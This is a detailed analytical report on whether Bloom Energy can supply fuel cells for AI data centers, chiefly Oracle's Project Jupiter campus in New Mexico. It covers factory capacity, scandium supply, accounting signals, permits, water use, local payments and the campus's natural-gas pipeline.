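In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. SemiAnalysis sells the data to investors and equipment companies, and outsiders can't check its list of projects. But it counted 22 manufacturers with large orders, up from 12 a year earlier, so developers seem to be buying whatever they can get. Pandey and colleagues had already found that suppliers that could still take orders and deliver soon tended to win, almost regardless of their equipment's other qualities.

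Fuel cells make up only 3.8 GW of the orders, or about 5%, and nearly all of them are Bloom's. SemiAnalysis may be counting all 2.45 GW of Project Jupiter as a firm order, which would mean that Oracle's commitment has grown since April. Google's 900 MW plant, Nebius's 328 MW, the 72.9 MW in Hilliard and Oracle's original 1.2 GW add up to 2.5 GW. Replacing the 1.2 GW with Jupiter's 2.45 GW brings the sum to 3.75 GW, almost exactly the SemiAnalysis total. The match could also be a coincidence, because Bloom has other data center customers that could make up the difference.

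Holbrook and colleagues give permits as one of two main reasons for the move to fuel cells. They describe Jupiter's change from gas turbines and Nebius's similar change as "emergency pivots" after permit delays. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW Bloom plant got its air permit in 26 days for a $900 fee. The analysts warn that such a permit doesn't show that a project has a tenant, financing or gas. The Hilliard plant also needed an air-pollution permit, and so does Jupiter, although 董 reports that Sridhar said on the October call that Bloom's systems don't need one.

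The other reason is labor. Large combined-cycle plants need specialized pipe welders and boilermakers, and the US has only about 10,200 boilermakers. Engines need electricians and mechanics, whom the data center is also trying to hire. Fuel cells need none of the scarce trades used to build large turbine plants, and Bloom trains its own staff to install and maintain them.

The analysts weigh these advantages against the difficulty of running a very large fuel-cell plant without a grid connection. When a short circuit occurs, a turbine or engine can briefly supply five to ten times its normal current, which lets circuit breakers detect the fault and disconnect it. The electronics in a fuel-cell system limit the surge to about 1.2 to 2 times normal, so ordinary breakers may not react reliably. Engineers can solve this by adding equipment such as synchronous condensers, large spinning machines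 that supply the missing current.

The plant also needs many supercapacitors to keep up with changes in AI's power demand. Holbrook and colleagues learned from industry contacts that Bloom installs roughly two megawatts of them for every three megawatts of fuel cells. At that ratio, Jupiter's 2.45 GW would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation they cite is 58 MW.

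## Making and installing the fuel cells on time

Bloom can probably make 1.2 GW of fuel cells for Oracle by the end of 2027 while supplying its other customers. It has installed smaller plants very quickly. But its accounts suggest that deliveries for Oracle had barely begun by the middle of 2026, and a gigawatt project depends on many things Bloom doesn't control.

### Factory capacity

Bloom has two main factories. It prints electrodes onto ceramic sheets and assembles the cells into columns in Fremont, California, and builds the finished systems in Newark, Delaware. The Fremont plant opened in July 2022 after a $200 million investment, according to Bloom Energy. It covers 164,000 square feet, and a fire or a long breakdown in that one building could stop all of Bloom's cell production.

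In mid-2025 Bloom could make about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and planned to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Increasing capacity to meet demand*. Fortune (2025) later gave the company's goal as 10 GW a year from Fremont and Newark. In April 2026 Sridhar told investors that the existing "footprint" could support up to 5 GW a year, and that Bloom would eventually need new factories (MarketBeat's *Bloom Energy Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026)). Bloom still has to buy and start up the machines to fill that floor space, and Sridhar said it was adding "hundreds of megawatts a quarter." If it added 300 MW a quarter, Bloom would go from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to 5 GW in the middle of 2029.

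Product revenue gives a rough check on the 2 GW target. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about $1.07 billion. At the $2,940 per kW that AEP appears to have paid, Bloom sold

$1,070 million ÷ $2,940 per kW ≈ 364,000 kW,

or 364 MW, in three months. Replacement stacks add about 75 MW a quarter, going by TD Cowen's estimate of 300 MW a year. The total is equivalent to about 1.76 GW a year, so the expansion looks close to schedule.

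Bloom's own rule of thumb implies a lower figure, about 307 MW sold in the third quarter. Its managers said that 2 GW of capacity would support "about 4x our 2025 revenue," I/O Fund reports. That revenue was $2.02 billion, so each kilowatt would bring in about $4,040, including service and installation. SemiAnalysis's much lower price per kilowatt would imply sales of about 610 MW, more than a 2 GW factory could make in a quarter.

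董 reports that Bloom spent $231 million on the expansion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly at Fremont and Newark, four times as much as in the previous year. Its chief financial officer, Simon Edwards, warned that the cost of starting new production lines would hold down profit margins in 2027.

### Who else wants the fuel cells

In April 2026, Sridhar said that more than half of Bloom's data center backlog came from customers other than Oracle. The table lists the largest known claims on Bloom's output.

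| Customer or financier | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.2 GW contracted, up to 2.8 GW planned | Deployment of the first 1.2 GW continues into 2027 |
| AEP, for Google in Wyoming | About 900 MW | No later than 2030 |
| Nebius in New Jersey | 328 MW | First power ready by October 2026 |
| Amazon's site in Hilliard, Ohio | 72.9 MW | No firm date |
| Brookfield | $5 billion in 2025, then a $25 billion expansion in June 2026 | Most sites unnamed |

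Brookfield's ventures probably buy some of the equipment for Oracle, so adding Brookfield's money to the other orders could count that equipment twice. Newer business includes a first shipment to Texas in the third quarter. Indelible, a partner, also plans to build plants with Bloom's fuel cells on US Army bases, but the Army has awarded it the leases only conditionally.

AEP's delay makes Oracle's position easier because Bloom can use the factory time for other customers. Between February and May 2026, AEP changed the target in its investor presentations from the end of 2028 to "no later than 2030," according to Daldrup and colleagues.

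If Bloom made 2 GW of fuel cells in 2027 and used 0.3 GW for replacements, it would have about 1.7 GW left for new plants. Finishing Oracle's 1.2 GW that year would take less than half of this if deliveries were steady. The remaining 1.6 GW of the agreement would take nearly two more years to fill if Oracle got half of the 1.7 GW each year and Bloom expanded no further.

Oracle could also lose its place in line if a site isn't ready on time. Customers are paying in advance to reserve capacity, and Bloom's deferred revenue and customer deposits rose from $144 million to $445 million in the first half of 2026. Bloom can move equipment between projects, so it has little reason to hold hundreds of megawatts for a campus that can't use them. A site that is ready a year late may have to wait for a new delivery date.

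### Scandium and hot boxes

Scandium oxide is the material most likely to limit production. Daldrup and colleagues estimate that Bloom buys about 37 metric tons of it for each gigawatt of fuel cells. Oracle's orders would then need

1.2 GW × 37 tons per GW ≈ 44 tons

for the contracted capacity, or 104 tons for the full 2.8 GW. The whole world produced about 79 tons in 2025. Besides betting against Bloom, Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet on NioCorp, which plans to mine scandium in Nebraska, so it stood to gain twice from fears of a shortage.

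Their own figures don't point to a scandium shortage in 2026 at Bloom's likely rate of production. They expect about 83 tons to be available after other buyers take their share, and Bloom would need only 52 to 59 tons to make 1.1 to 1.3 GW of new fuel cells and 0.3 GW of replacements. Their model shows a shortage in 2026 only if Bloom ships about 2 GW. By 2028 it shows one under every Wall Street forecast they examined, though Bloom could delay the shortage by using less scandium per cell or drawing on stocks it hasn't disclosed.

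Dependence on China is the more immediate risk. Daldrup and colleagues attribute about 86% of the expected 2026 scandium supply to China, which has required a license for each scandium export since April 2025. Even if Bloom got all of the other 14%, it would be enough for only about 0.45 GW of fuel cells. Licensing could sharply reduce scandium exports, as the same controls did for yttrium. China's yttrium exports to the US fell from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls to 17 tons in the eight months through the end of 2025.

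Bloom says its supply chain can support up to 25 GW a year and that it recovers scandium from the waste of other mining operations, but it doesn't disclose its suppliers or volumes. Its rising sales are some evidence that it has met its supply needs so far, but they don't show where the scandium comes from, because Chinese material can reach Bloom inside parts made elsewhere.

A Thai subsidiary of the Chinese company Three Circle shipped Bloom more than 154 tons of ceramic electrolyte sheets between July 2024 and November 2025. Based on Daldrup and colleagues' estimate of the scandium in each cell, a gigawatt of fuel cells needs about 227 tons of sheets, so this supplier alone provided enough for roughly 0.7 GW. Bloom's Fremont factory therefore depends on outside suppliers for the most delicate part of the cell. Gordhandas (2026) explains in *Can Bloom Energy build them?* that such suppliers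 can't expand quickly because they have to fire the thin sheets above 1,300 degrees Celsius, and a batch that gets 20 degrees too hot warps.

Another possible limit is the hot box, the sealed module that houses the cells. According to Gordhandas, MTAR Technologies in Hyderabad, India, makes 60% to 70% of Bloom's hot boxes and is expanding from 8,000 to 12,000 a year. If each one holds a 65 kW power module,

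12,000 × 65 kW = 780,000 kW,

or 0.78 GW. At MTAR's current share, all suppliers together would provide 1.1 to 1.3 GW a year. That roughly matches Bloom's likely sales in 2026 but falls well short of 2 GW, so Bloom needs MTAR to expand again or other manufacturers to make up the difference.

### The 55-day installation

In July 2025 Bloom promised to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days, and it did so in 55. Power Technology describes this as a month ahead of the standard schedule. Sridhar later said that the companies' first project was in Utah and that power reached the site in less than two months, which fits the 55-day figure.

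Bloom hasn't said how large the plant was or when it started counting the days. If it counted from the announcement on July 24, the plant was running by September 17, 2025. Bloom could also have counted from the day Oracle placed the order, or from the day crews arrived at a prepared site.

Bloom's sales give a rough upper limit on the size of the Utah plant. Its product revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $384 million, equivalent to 130 MW at AEP's price. About $290 million of that, or roughly 100 MW, came from the Brookfield ventures, which may have bought the equipment for Utah. The plant was probably smaller than 130 MW, because Bloom also supplied other customers that quarter.

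Even at 100 MW, Bloom would have installed about 1.8 MW a day. At that rate, the maximum planned for Project Jupiter would take

2,450 MW ÷ 1.82 MW per day ≈ 1,350 days,

or 3.7 years. Bloom could shorten this by working on several blocks at once, and four teams at the Utah pace would need about 11 months. They would also need four times as many electricians and cranes, and the factories would have to send them more than 2 GW of fuel cells within a year.

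Much must have been in place in Utah before the 55 days began, because that is too short a time to build a long gas pipeline or, in most places, to get an air permit. Bloom must also have already built most of the fuel cells or reserved factory time for them. The 55 days are therefore good evidence of how fast Bloom can do the last stage of a project, but not of how long the whole project takes.

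Nebius is a better guide because its timetable includes local approval. According to Sridhar, the New Jersey planning board approved the fuel cells within three months of the contract, and the first power was ready two months later. That is still fast, but it covers only the first part of a 328 MW plant. The site had also been planned around a gas-fired power plant, so Nebius had probably already arranged a gas supply.

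Bloom has since started delivering its systems on skids, or ready-made steel frames, which Sridhar says cuts on-site work time by nearly a factor of ten. If he is right, installation will become an even smaller part of the schedule. AEP's 900 MW plant, which uses the same technology, may not be finished until 2030.

### What Bloom's 2026 results show

In February 2026 Bloom Energy (2026) forecast revenue of $3.1 billion to $3.3 billion for the year. It has since raised the forecast three times. The last column of the table divides product revenue by AEP's price to estimate how much new capacity Bloom sold.

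| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Cash from operations | New full-year revenue forecast | Estimated capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $751 million | 130% | $73.6 million | $3.4–3.8 billion | 222 MW |
| Second | $1,065 million | 166% | $226.4 million | $3.9–4.2 billion | 318 MW |
| Third | $1,240 million | 138% | −$27.1 million | $4.4–4.6 billion | 364 MW |

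The estimates add up to about 0.9 GW in nine months. Analysts think Bloom deployed 0.7 to 0.8 GW in all of 2025, including replacements, so it can clearly make far more fuel cells than before. To reach its forecast, Bloom must bring in another $1.34 billion to $1.54 billion in the fourth quarter.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026) interprets the latest increase as a sign that AI customers want their fuel cells sooner than expected. That may be true of customers with finished sites. But Bloom's managers said that where revenue ended up in the range would depend on a few deliveries near the end of the year, and that the timing of those deliveries depended on whether customers were ready.

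Bloom can report revenue well before it receives the cash, because it records a sale when control of the equipment passes to the buyer, while the contract may let the buyer pay in stages. For example, a buyer might owe $60 million of a $100 million order on delivery and the other $40 million once the fuel cells are running. On delivery, Bloom can report all $100 million as revenue. It receives $60 million and lists the other $40 million as a contract asset, which is revenue it has recorded but can't yet bill for. If the site has no gas, the fuel cells can't run, and Bloom can't bill for the $40 million until they do.

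Bloom Energy had $428 million of contract assets in June 2026, up from $241 million six months earlier. About $63 million of that was long-term, meaning Bloom didn't expect to bill for it for at least another year. Related parties, mainly the Brookfield ventures, owed three-quarters of the long-term amount. Daldrup and colleagues argue that Bloom has been booking sales well before anyone uses the fuel cells. The long-term amount partly supports this claim, but it is small compared with the $1.8 billion of revenue Bloom reported in those six months.

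The third-quarter cash outflow also has a more ordinary explanation. Edwards attributed it to inventory, contract assets and unpaid bills, which tend to grow when a manufacturer's sales more than double. Bloom's operations still brought in $272.9 million over nine months, according to EconoTimes. The outflow shows that Bloom can have a record quarter for sales while many customers have yet to pay, and possibly to receive their power, but one bad quarter is not a sign that the business is failing.

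### The pace that 1.2 GW requires

Bloom hasn't promised to finish Oracle's first 1.2 GW by the end of 2027. To do so, it would have 20.6 months from April 13, 2026:

1,200 MW ÷ 20.6 months ≈ 58 MW per month,

or 175 MW per quarter. That is about half of what Bloom sold to all customers in the third quarter of 2026, by the AEP price. The fuel cells also have to reach their sites early enough for crews to install them. If that takes three months, the factories have 17.6 months and the pace rises to about 205 MW per quarter.

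Bloom's accounting for Oracle's warrant suggests a much slower start. Bloom had deducted about 5.5% of the warrant's cost from revenue by June 30 and expected to deduct another 28% over the following year. If those percentages track deliveries, the amount left to deliver in the second half of 2027 depends on how many orders Bloom is spreading the cost over.

| | Cost spread over 1.2 GW | Cost spread over 2.8 GW |
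|---|---|---|
| Delivered by June 30, 2026 | 0.07 GW | 0.15 GW |
| Expected from July 2026 to June 2027 | 0.34 GW | 0.79 GW |
| Left to deliver by the end of 2027 | 0.80 GW | 0.26 GW |
| Pace needed in the second half of 2027 | 0.40 GW per quarter | 0.13 GW per quarter |

If Bloom is spreading the cost over 1.2 GW, it would have to send Oracle 0.40 GW per quarter in late 2027, more than it sold to all its customers in the third quarter of 2026. A factory with a capacity of 2 GW a year makes 0.5 GW a quarter, so Bloom could do this only if other customers waited or its factories kept growing. Some deliveries would probably slip into 2028. If Bloom is spreading the cost over 2.8 GW, the deadline looks easy to meet.

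Sales to the Brookfield ventures came to about $1.24 billion between August 2025 and June 2026, enough for 0.42 GW at AEP's price. If all of that was for Oracle, deliveries were further along than the warrant entries suggest, but the ventures were probably also buying for other customers. Either way, deliveries through Brookfield had almost stopped by the second quarter.

Neither figure measures whether the fuel cells are running. If the Jupiter campus takes its full 2.45 GW from the 2.8 GW maximum, at least 0.85 GW of the contracted capacity is for Jupiter, where work on the power plant had not begun by mid-October. Bloom could deliver every unit on time, and most of them could still have no gas to run on.

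### How an outsider could spot a delay

A few lines in Bloom's quarterly accounts would show a delay before either company announced one. The first two targets in the table assume steady deliveries from July 2026 to December 2027.

| What to check | Second quarter of 2026 | What would fit 1.2 GW by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant cost charged against revenue | $5.0 million | $20–51 million per quarter |
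| Sales to related parties | $2.8 million | $510–560 million per quarter, if Brookfield ventures buy all of Oracle's fuel cells |
| Part of the warrant asset that Bloom expects to use within a year | $91.0 million of $306.5 million | A rising share each quarter |
| Contract assets | $428 million, or 40% of the quarter's revenue | Growth no faster than revenue |

The warrant cost is the most useful of these signs because it relates only to Oracle. Sales to related parties are a weaker sign, since another financier may be buying the equipment. Contract assets cover all of Bloom's customers, so a rise could come from a delay at another customer's site.

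Bloom's total revenue is a poor warning sign of delays, because Bloom can sell a late site's fuel cells to someone else. Changes in a customer's own documents may reveal a delay sooner. For example, AEP moved its Wyoming date by up to two years, and Bloom did not lower its forecast. For Oracle, the equivalent would be a later date for first power at a named site, or a change in its statements from fuel cells in operation to fuel cells "delivered".

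## Project Jupiter's change from gas turbines to fuel cells

Oracle dropped gas turbines for fuel cells seven months after construction began at Project Jupiter. The new plan cuts local air pollution and the water used to make electricity. But it still depends on a new gas pipeline, and the developers had to reapply for an air permit.

### The campus and its $165 billion price

The campus is in Santa Teresa, in the desert a few miles north of the Mexican border. In September 2025, the New Mexico Economic Development Department's *Fiscal Impact Analysis and Economic Impact of the Expansion of Project Jupiter* described a site of about 1,400 acres, with 400 for the data centers, 270 for the power plant and 730 for construction logistics and possible expansion. On a press tour, Mahesh Thiagarajan, the head of Oracle's cloud division, put the site at about 700 acres (Casillas, 2026, *ABC-7 gets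 behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site*). He was probably counting only the data centers and the power plant.

The $165 billion is the amount of industrial revenue bonds that Doña Ana County's commissioners approved, by four to one, in September 2025. These bonds give a new business a tax break without putting the county in debt. The companies sell the bonds and raise the money themselves, according to WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a budget. In Bloom's comparison, a 1 GW AI data center costs about $61 billion to build and run for five years, so even a 2.2 GW campus would cost about $134 billion over that time.

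Project Jupiter's plans grew quickly. In February 2025 the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets expected to spend $5 billion over a decade, according to *Developer must guarantee Project Jupiter's rosy promises* (2025). That autumn, Maldonado's *Project Jupiter*, a critical presentation to state legislators, listed four data centers and a 700 MW gas plant. The state's economists expected more than 1,200 MW of demand. The developers later sought permits for 2,210 MW of gas turbines.

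State economists said the goal was to finish the main data centers and the power plant in the third quarter of 2028. In June 2026 an Oracle official told WNYC that the first computers would be running by the end of the year if construction went as planned. Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* gives a later estimate for the first buildings, mid-2027 at the earliest. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the campus will reach 2.2 GW and be complete in late 2028.

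### Who does what

| Party | Part in the project |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will use the computers, which it rents through Oracle |
| Oracle | Tenant with an 18-year lease; responsible for securing power |
| BorderPlex Digital Assets | Austin company that brought the project to the state and presented it at public meetings |
| STACK Infrastructure | Develops the data centers |
| A unit of Blue Owl | Received Oracle's force majeure notice as the campus's developer |
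| Yucca Growth Infrastructure | Applicant for the fuel cells' air permit |
| Bloom Energy | Supplies the fuel cells and will operate the power plant |

Some of these roles overlap. Cleanview names BorderPlex as Oracle's landlord, but Oracle sent its notice to the Blue Owl unit. Blue Owl manages the funds that own STACK, so the unit is probably STACK or a company set up to hold the campus. BorderPlex's role may also have shrunk. Oracle announced the fuel cells with BorderPlex in April, but in June it said that it and Yucca had made the decision.

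The New Mexico Environment Department's *10883 Yucca Growth Infrastructure-YGI Microgrid Modeling Review Report* (2026) identifies Bloom as the plant's operator, so Bloom will be responsible for keeping it running.

### From two gas plants to one fuel cell plant

Under the first plan, the East and West Microgrids would have powered the campus with gas turbines, with diesel generators as backup. Acoma LLC applied for the two air permits. Cleanview matched the equipment in the applications to two classes of large General Electric turbine. The state's economists expected the gas plant to condense steam with water from a cooling tower, which implies that it would have used the turbines' exhaust heat to generate more electricity.

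On April 27, 2026, the developers withdrew those applications and replaced both plants with a single microgrid of up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells on the main campus. The Environment Department's review describes 425 housings with 2,275 exhaust stacks. The boundary in its air model encloses about 300 acres, slightly more than the state's economists had listed for the gas plant. Oracle told Casillas that the finished site would have 7,000 fuel cells. If it meant Bloom's 325 kW Energy Servers, they would total 2.275 GW, a little below the maximum.

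Spare fuel cells will replace most of the diesel backup. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (Robin, 2026), Oracle's head of infrastructure planning also described a small grid substation, of a size that normally serves homes. The substation will mainly supply the office building and help start and test equipment, and it could provide "limited backup power" in an emergency.

Unlike diesel generators, spare fuel cells don't have their own fuel on site, so they can't help if the gas supply fails. A small substation can't run an AI campus either. Oracle may be willing to accept the risk of an outage because a company training an AI model can save its progress and resume afterward, though customers who use the model to answer questions would lose service.

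### How much of the 2.45 GW is spare

Robin wrote that the plant would have "substantial redundancy" and that the project "doesn't need all of it." She gave no figure, but an offer that Oracle and Yucca made to the state in October allows an estimate. They proposed a permit condition limiting how many megawatts the fuel cells could produce. According to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*, the limit would lower emissions by about 35% without reducing the campus's planned computing capacity. If emissions fall in line with output, and the earlier application assumed 2.45 GW running all the time, the limit is about

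2.45 GW × (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.6 GW.

That leaves about 0.85 GW, or roughly a third of the plant, as spare capacity. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.2 GW for the campus is therefore probably too high, unless it measures something other than the campus's power draw.

Breakdowns alone don't easily explain a reserve this large. Bloom's rule of thumb is about 10% extra capacity, and AEP's plant for Google has about 28%. Wear accounts for some of the difference at Jupiter. If the fuel cells delivered only 86% of their rating, as Delaware's fleet did, meeting 1.6 GW of demand would take about 1.85 GW of equipment. Adding 10% for breakdowns would bring the total to about 2.05 GW.

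Oracle could therefore probably run its planned campus with 0.4 GW less capacity than the maximum. That much capacity would be worth more than $1 billion at the price AEP appears to have paid, so a smaller order for Jupiter is quite plausible. Robin suggested another use for the surplus, writing that Oracle would "love" to connect the plant to the grid and sell power to New Mexicans, but would first need a much larger connection and regulators' approval.

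### Why Oracle switched

Robin presented the change as a response to residents' concerns about air pollution and water. She added that fuel cells would make carbon capture easier and could later run on hydrogen or biogas if those fuels become commercially viable.

Some evidence supports this account. Early in 2026 the *Santa Fe New Mexican* reported that the project would need a million gallons of water a day, and WNYC describes the switch as following that report. The new design also addresses both complaints. But on March 3, eight weeks before the switch, Pitcock was still urging the state to approve the turbines. He mentioned fuel cells only as something Oracle might add, along with or instead of solar power, as New Mexico worked toward its 2045 climate goals. Residents had been objecting for months by then, so their objections alone don't explain the timing.

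ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter* links the change to problems getting the gas pipeline approved. A state office had refused permits for the pipeline in March, and federal staff had challenged the application. The dates fit, but fuel cells need the pipeline too, even though they use less gas than turbines to generate the same electricity.

Trouble with the air permits better explains the change. The Environment Department had postponed its decision on the turbines until July, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans*. Fuel cells emit so little NOx that a permit for them should be easier to get, and SemiAnalysis described the switch as an emergency response to permit delays. But Oracle had to restart the application, and by December it had waited well past July.

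The developers may also have had trouble getting turbines. New buyers of large turbines faced waits beyond 2030, and Cleanview saw no generating equipment in satellite images from April. This evidence is weak, because the developers could have reserved turbines without having any on site.

The permits were probably the main reason for the switch to fuel cells. Oracle's explanation could still be true, since the lower pollution that residents wanted should also make the new permit easier to obtain.

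Robin's claim that fuel cells offer a "clearer path" toward complying with New Mexico's Energy Transition Act is less convincing. The act requires 50% renewable electricity by 2030, but a late amendment to a 2025 law effectively exempts microgrids until 2035. *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzmán, 2026) reports that critics called the amendment an "end run around public regulation." State senator Jeff Steinborn has proposed applying the renewable standards to microgrids above 20 MW. Neither turbines nor fuel cells running on natural gas would meet those standards.

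Oracle has separately promised to match all of the campus's electricity with carbon-free energy by 2031. Willis (2026) notes in *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* that the new solar or wind farms may not supply the campus directly. According to Cleanview, the developers have committed to build 1,000 MW of renewables by 2032. If that were all solar, it would average about 250 MW, less than a sixth of the campus's output under the proposed limit.

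### Will residents' electricity bills rise?

Oracle's most believable promise is that it won't raise electricity rates, because the campus will make its own power and the local utility has to serve only the small substation. This doesn't depend on fuel cells, since Stack Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Onsite Generation* (2025) included the same promise when the plan was still to use turbines.

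The campus could still affect bills by raising the price of gas, which many power plants burn. The planned pipeline can carry 400 million cubic feet a day, according to Food & Water Watch's *Project Jupiter Data Center Unmasks Big Tech’s Playbook* (2026). That is less than half a percent of US production, so any effect on national prices should be small. Local prices could rise more if regional pipelines are full.

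The promise would be harder to keep if Oracle sold its surplus or asked for a large grid connection because its gas supply was late. Either would require new lines and substations, and regulators would decide how much of the cost other customers had to bear. Oracle has said it will pay for the project's energy infrastructure, but it hasn't proposed a specific connection, so no one can check whether its plans match that promise.

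### Water for power, cooling and construction

A speaker at a June 2026 open house called fuel cells "water neutral", according to KRWG's *Project Jupiter open house attracted supporters, concerned community members and protesters* (2026). This is roughly right for normal operation, but the cells need water for startup and some maintenance.

Oracle plans to cool the computers by circulating liquid in sealed pipes instead of evaporating water. It estimates that the cooling system and the fuel cells together need about 11 million gallons, which Ferreira (2026), in *Project Jupiter AI data center build raises concerns about water usage*, describes as a one-time fill.

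Construction has used far more water so far. An emergency well pumped more than 103 million gallons for the project from April to late August 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, obtained the meter readings from the state, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter site work continues despite high court’s pause on permits*. The state Supreme Court stopped the pumping in August, at least temporarily.

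| Use | Amount of water | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First fill of cooling system and fuel cells | About 11 million gallons, once | Non-potable wells |
| Normal operation | As much as nine households use, by Oracle's estimate | Non-potable wells |
| Kitchens and restrooms | Like other office buildings, according to Oracle | Public drinking water |
| Work on the site, April to late August 2026 | More than 103 million gallons | Emergency well |

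The construction figure is more than nine times the one-time fill. It averages roughly 700,000 gallons a day, not far below the million gallons a day that caused alarm under the turbine plan. Construction will end, and Oracle's claim of "negligible" water use was about operating the campus, but residents who heard that claim have reason to feel misled.

The developers bought the rights to 2,400 acre-feet of water a year, or about 780 million gallons, from a sod farm. State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson told WNYC that the project was only using an existing right for a new purpose and wouldn't take water from farmers. Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, replied that the farm hadn't been using its full allotment, so some of it might only be "water on paper." If the campus pumped water that the farm had left in the ground, the aquifer would lose more than before. Groundwater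 in the area is already falling by more than a foot or two a year, according to an engineer at New Mexico State University, and a court settlement requires the state to retire 9,200 acres of irrigated farmland.

Cox's objection matters much less if Oracle's estimates are right, because 11 million gallons is 1.4% of the annual water right. The developers have also said total use will stay below the farm's historic level. Edward Ogaz, who grows 500 acres of chiles and leads the New Mexico Chile Association, accepts that promise and supports the plan, though he called the county's rushed presentation of the project "a fiasco."

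The project's use of drinking water has also caused confusion. In May, El Semanario (2026) reported that the project's governing documents called for water from the local drinking supply, which was already strained and in litigation with the state. In July, Oracle told the Environment Department that neither the fuel cells nor the cooling system would use drinking water. The newer plan is better for residents, and a binding limit would make it easier to enforce.

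### The $417 million and the jobs

The promised payments add up to

$360 million + $50 million + $6.9 million = $416.9 million.

The $360 million is for schools, infrastructure and local services, and the $50 million is for local water systems. The rest pays for workforce training, a youth club, habitat restoration and other community programs.

WNYC also mentions $12 million a year for the county budget. This is probably the same money as the $360 million, which equals 30 such payments. If so, inflation and the long wait reduce its value today to about $184 million, at the 5% discount rate the state's economists used.

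The payments replace property taxes that WNYC says would have totaled billions of dollars. Supporters say Doña Ana County might have received nothing without the tax break, because the developers threatened to build elsewhere. Manny Sanchez, who chairs the county commission, said the county had "never had that type of money." One in four children there lives in poverty. State representative Micaela Lara Cadena objected that the public had less than a month to examine the proposal before the vote, and that commissioners refused to wait another month for answers.

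Sales and income taxes would add to the payments, mostly during construction. State economists estimated that New Mexico's net gain would reach $110 million in the second year but fall below $6 million a year from the fifth year on, while the county would still gain about $24.5 million a year. These estimates rely on company information and predate the switch to fuel cells.

The number of permanent jobs is less certain. The state expected 750 direct jobs and 895 indirect ones, mainly from suppliers and workers' spending. Oracle usually promises 1,500 jobs on the site and in the community, which fits those figures, but its June announcement called all 1,500 "direct", twice the state's estimate. New Mexico also put more than $3 million toward training 95 people hired for the project, or about $32,000 each, according to D’Ammassa (2026) in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa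 Teresa*.

Oracle's promise to favor local workers is hard to check. At the end of June it could identify only 404 New Mexicans among 2,105 construction workers, and it had no matching ZIP code for about 1,600. State representative Sarah Silva took the gap as a sign that the company didn't care. Oracle replied that workers had reported their addresses voluntarily and that the county's official report didn't require them. By the October tour, officials counted more than 600 Doña Ana County residents among 4,400 workers, or about 14%. The local workforce had grown, but most workers appeared to come from elsewhere.

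### What had been built by late 2026

Construction started slowly. In April 2026, seven months after work began, Cleanview found foundations but no walls or steel frames in satellite images. At a sister campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe had finished the first building shell six months after clearing the land.

Work then sped up, and in late August cranes were lifting steel beams onto buildings that were already well above the ground. Crews also seemed to be working on the West Microgrid site, where trucks were pumping water from a large tank. Cox said he didn't know why the developers were still preparing land for a plant they had canceled. They may have been using the land for storage or water, but they hadn't publicly explained the work.

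In October, reporters visited the area set aside for fuel cells and an unfinished building where a cooling center was under construction. Gentin found that the developers were waiting for the state's decision on the air permit before starting the power plant. Food & Water Watch had complained in July that construction was continuing "without any assurance" that the developers could power the campus as planned.

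Continuing to build is risky, but the commercial reason for it is that finished buildings could begin earning money as soon as Bloom installs the first fuel cells, provided the permit and gas arrive in 2027. If either is late, each new building adds to the money tied up in a campus that can't operate.

Oracle's hope of switching on computers by the end of 2026 now looks unrealistic for anything beyond a small test. The grid substation might run a few racks of chips while engineers check the equipment, but large-scale computing has to wait for the fuel cells or another power source.

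## Getting natural gas to Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter still needs a pipeline because its fuel cells run on natural gas, as the originally planned turbines would have. The planned Green Chile pipeline is big enough, but New Mexico has twice refused to let it cross 0.63 mile of state land. The pipeline will probably start at least two months later than its new date of February 2027. Trucks could supply a small first phase until the pipeline is running, but hardly the whole campus.

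### How much gas the campus needs

In their latest air permit application, the developers wrote that the fuel cells rely on "a robust natural gas pipeline system", KSFR (2026) reports. With new cells at full output, 2.45 GW would use

2,450,000 kW × 24 hours × 5,811 Btu per kWh ≈ 342,000 million Btu per day.

Green Chile could carry 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is a million Btu), so new cells at full output would use about 85% of its capacity. Worn cells need more gas for the same power. The table also gives gas demand at 1.6 GW, the approximate output limit that Oracle and Yucca offered the state in October.

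| Condition of the cells | 2.45 GW, dekatherms per day | Share of pipeline | 1.6 GW, dekatherms per day | Share of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 342,000 | 85% | 223,000 | 56% |
| Lifetime average, from Bloom's data sheet | 419,000 | 105% | 274,000 | 68% |
| As worn as Delaware's first fleet | 456,000 | 114% | 298,000 | 74% |

If every fuel cell ran at full power, the plant would eventually need more gas than the pipeline can carry. That is unlikely, because about a third of the plant's capacity appears to be spare. At an output of 1.6 GW, the plant would need less gas than the pipeline can carry, even in the worst case.

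The switch to fuel cells didn't change the pipeline's size. The pipeline company, Transwestern, asked for 400,000 dekatherms a day in January, when the campus was still going to use turbines. In an efficient combined cycle, the 2,210 MW of turbines would have used about 335,000 dekatherms a day at full output, almost the same as 2.45 GW of new fuel cells would use.

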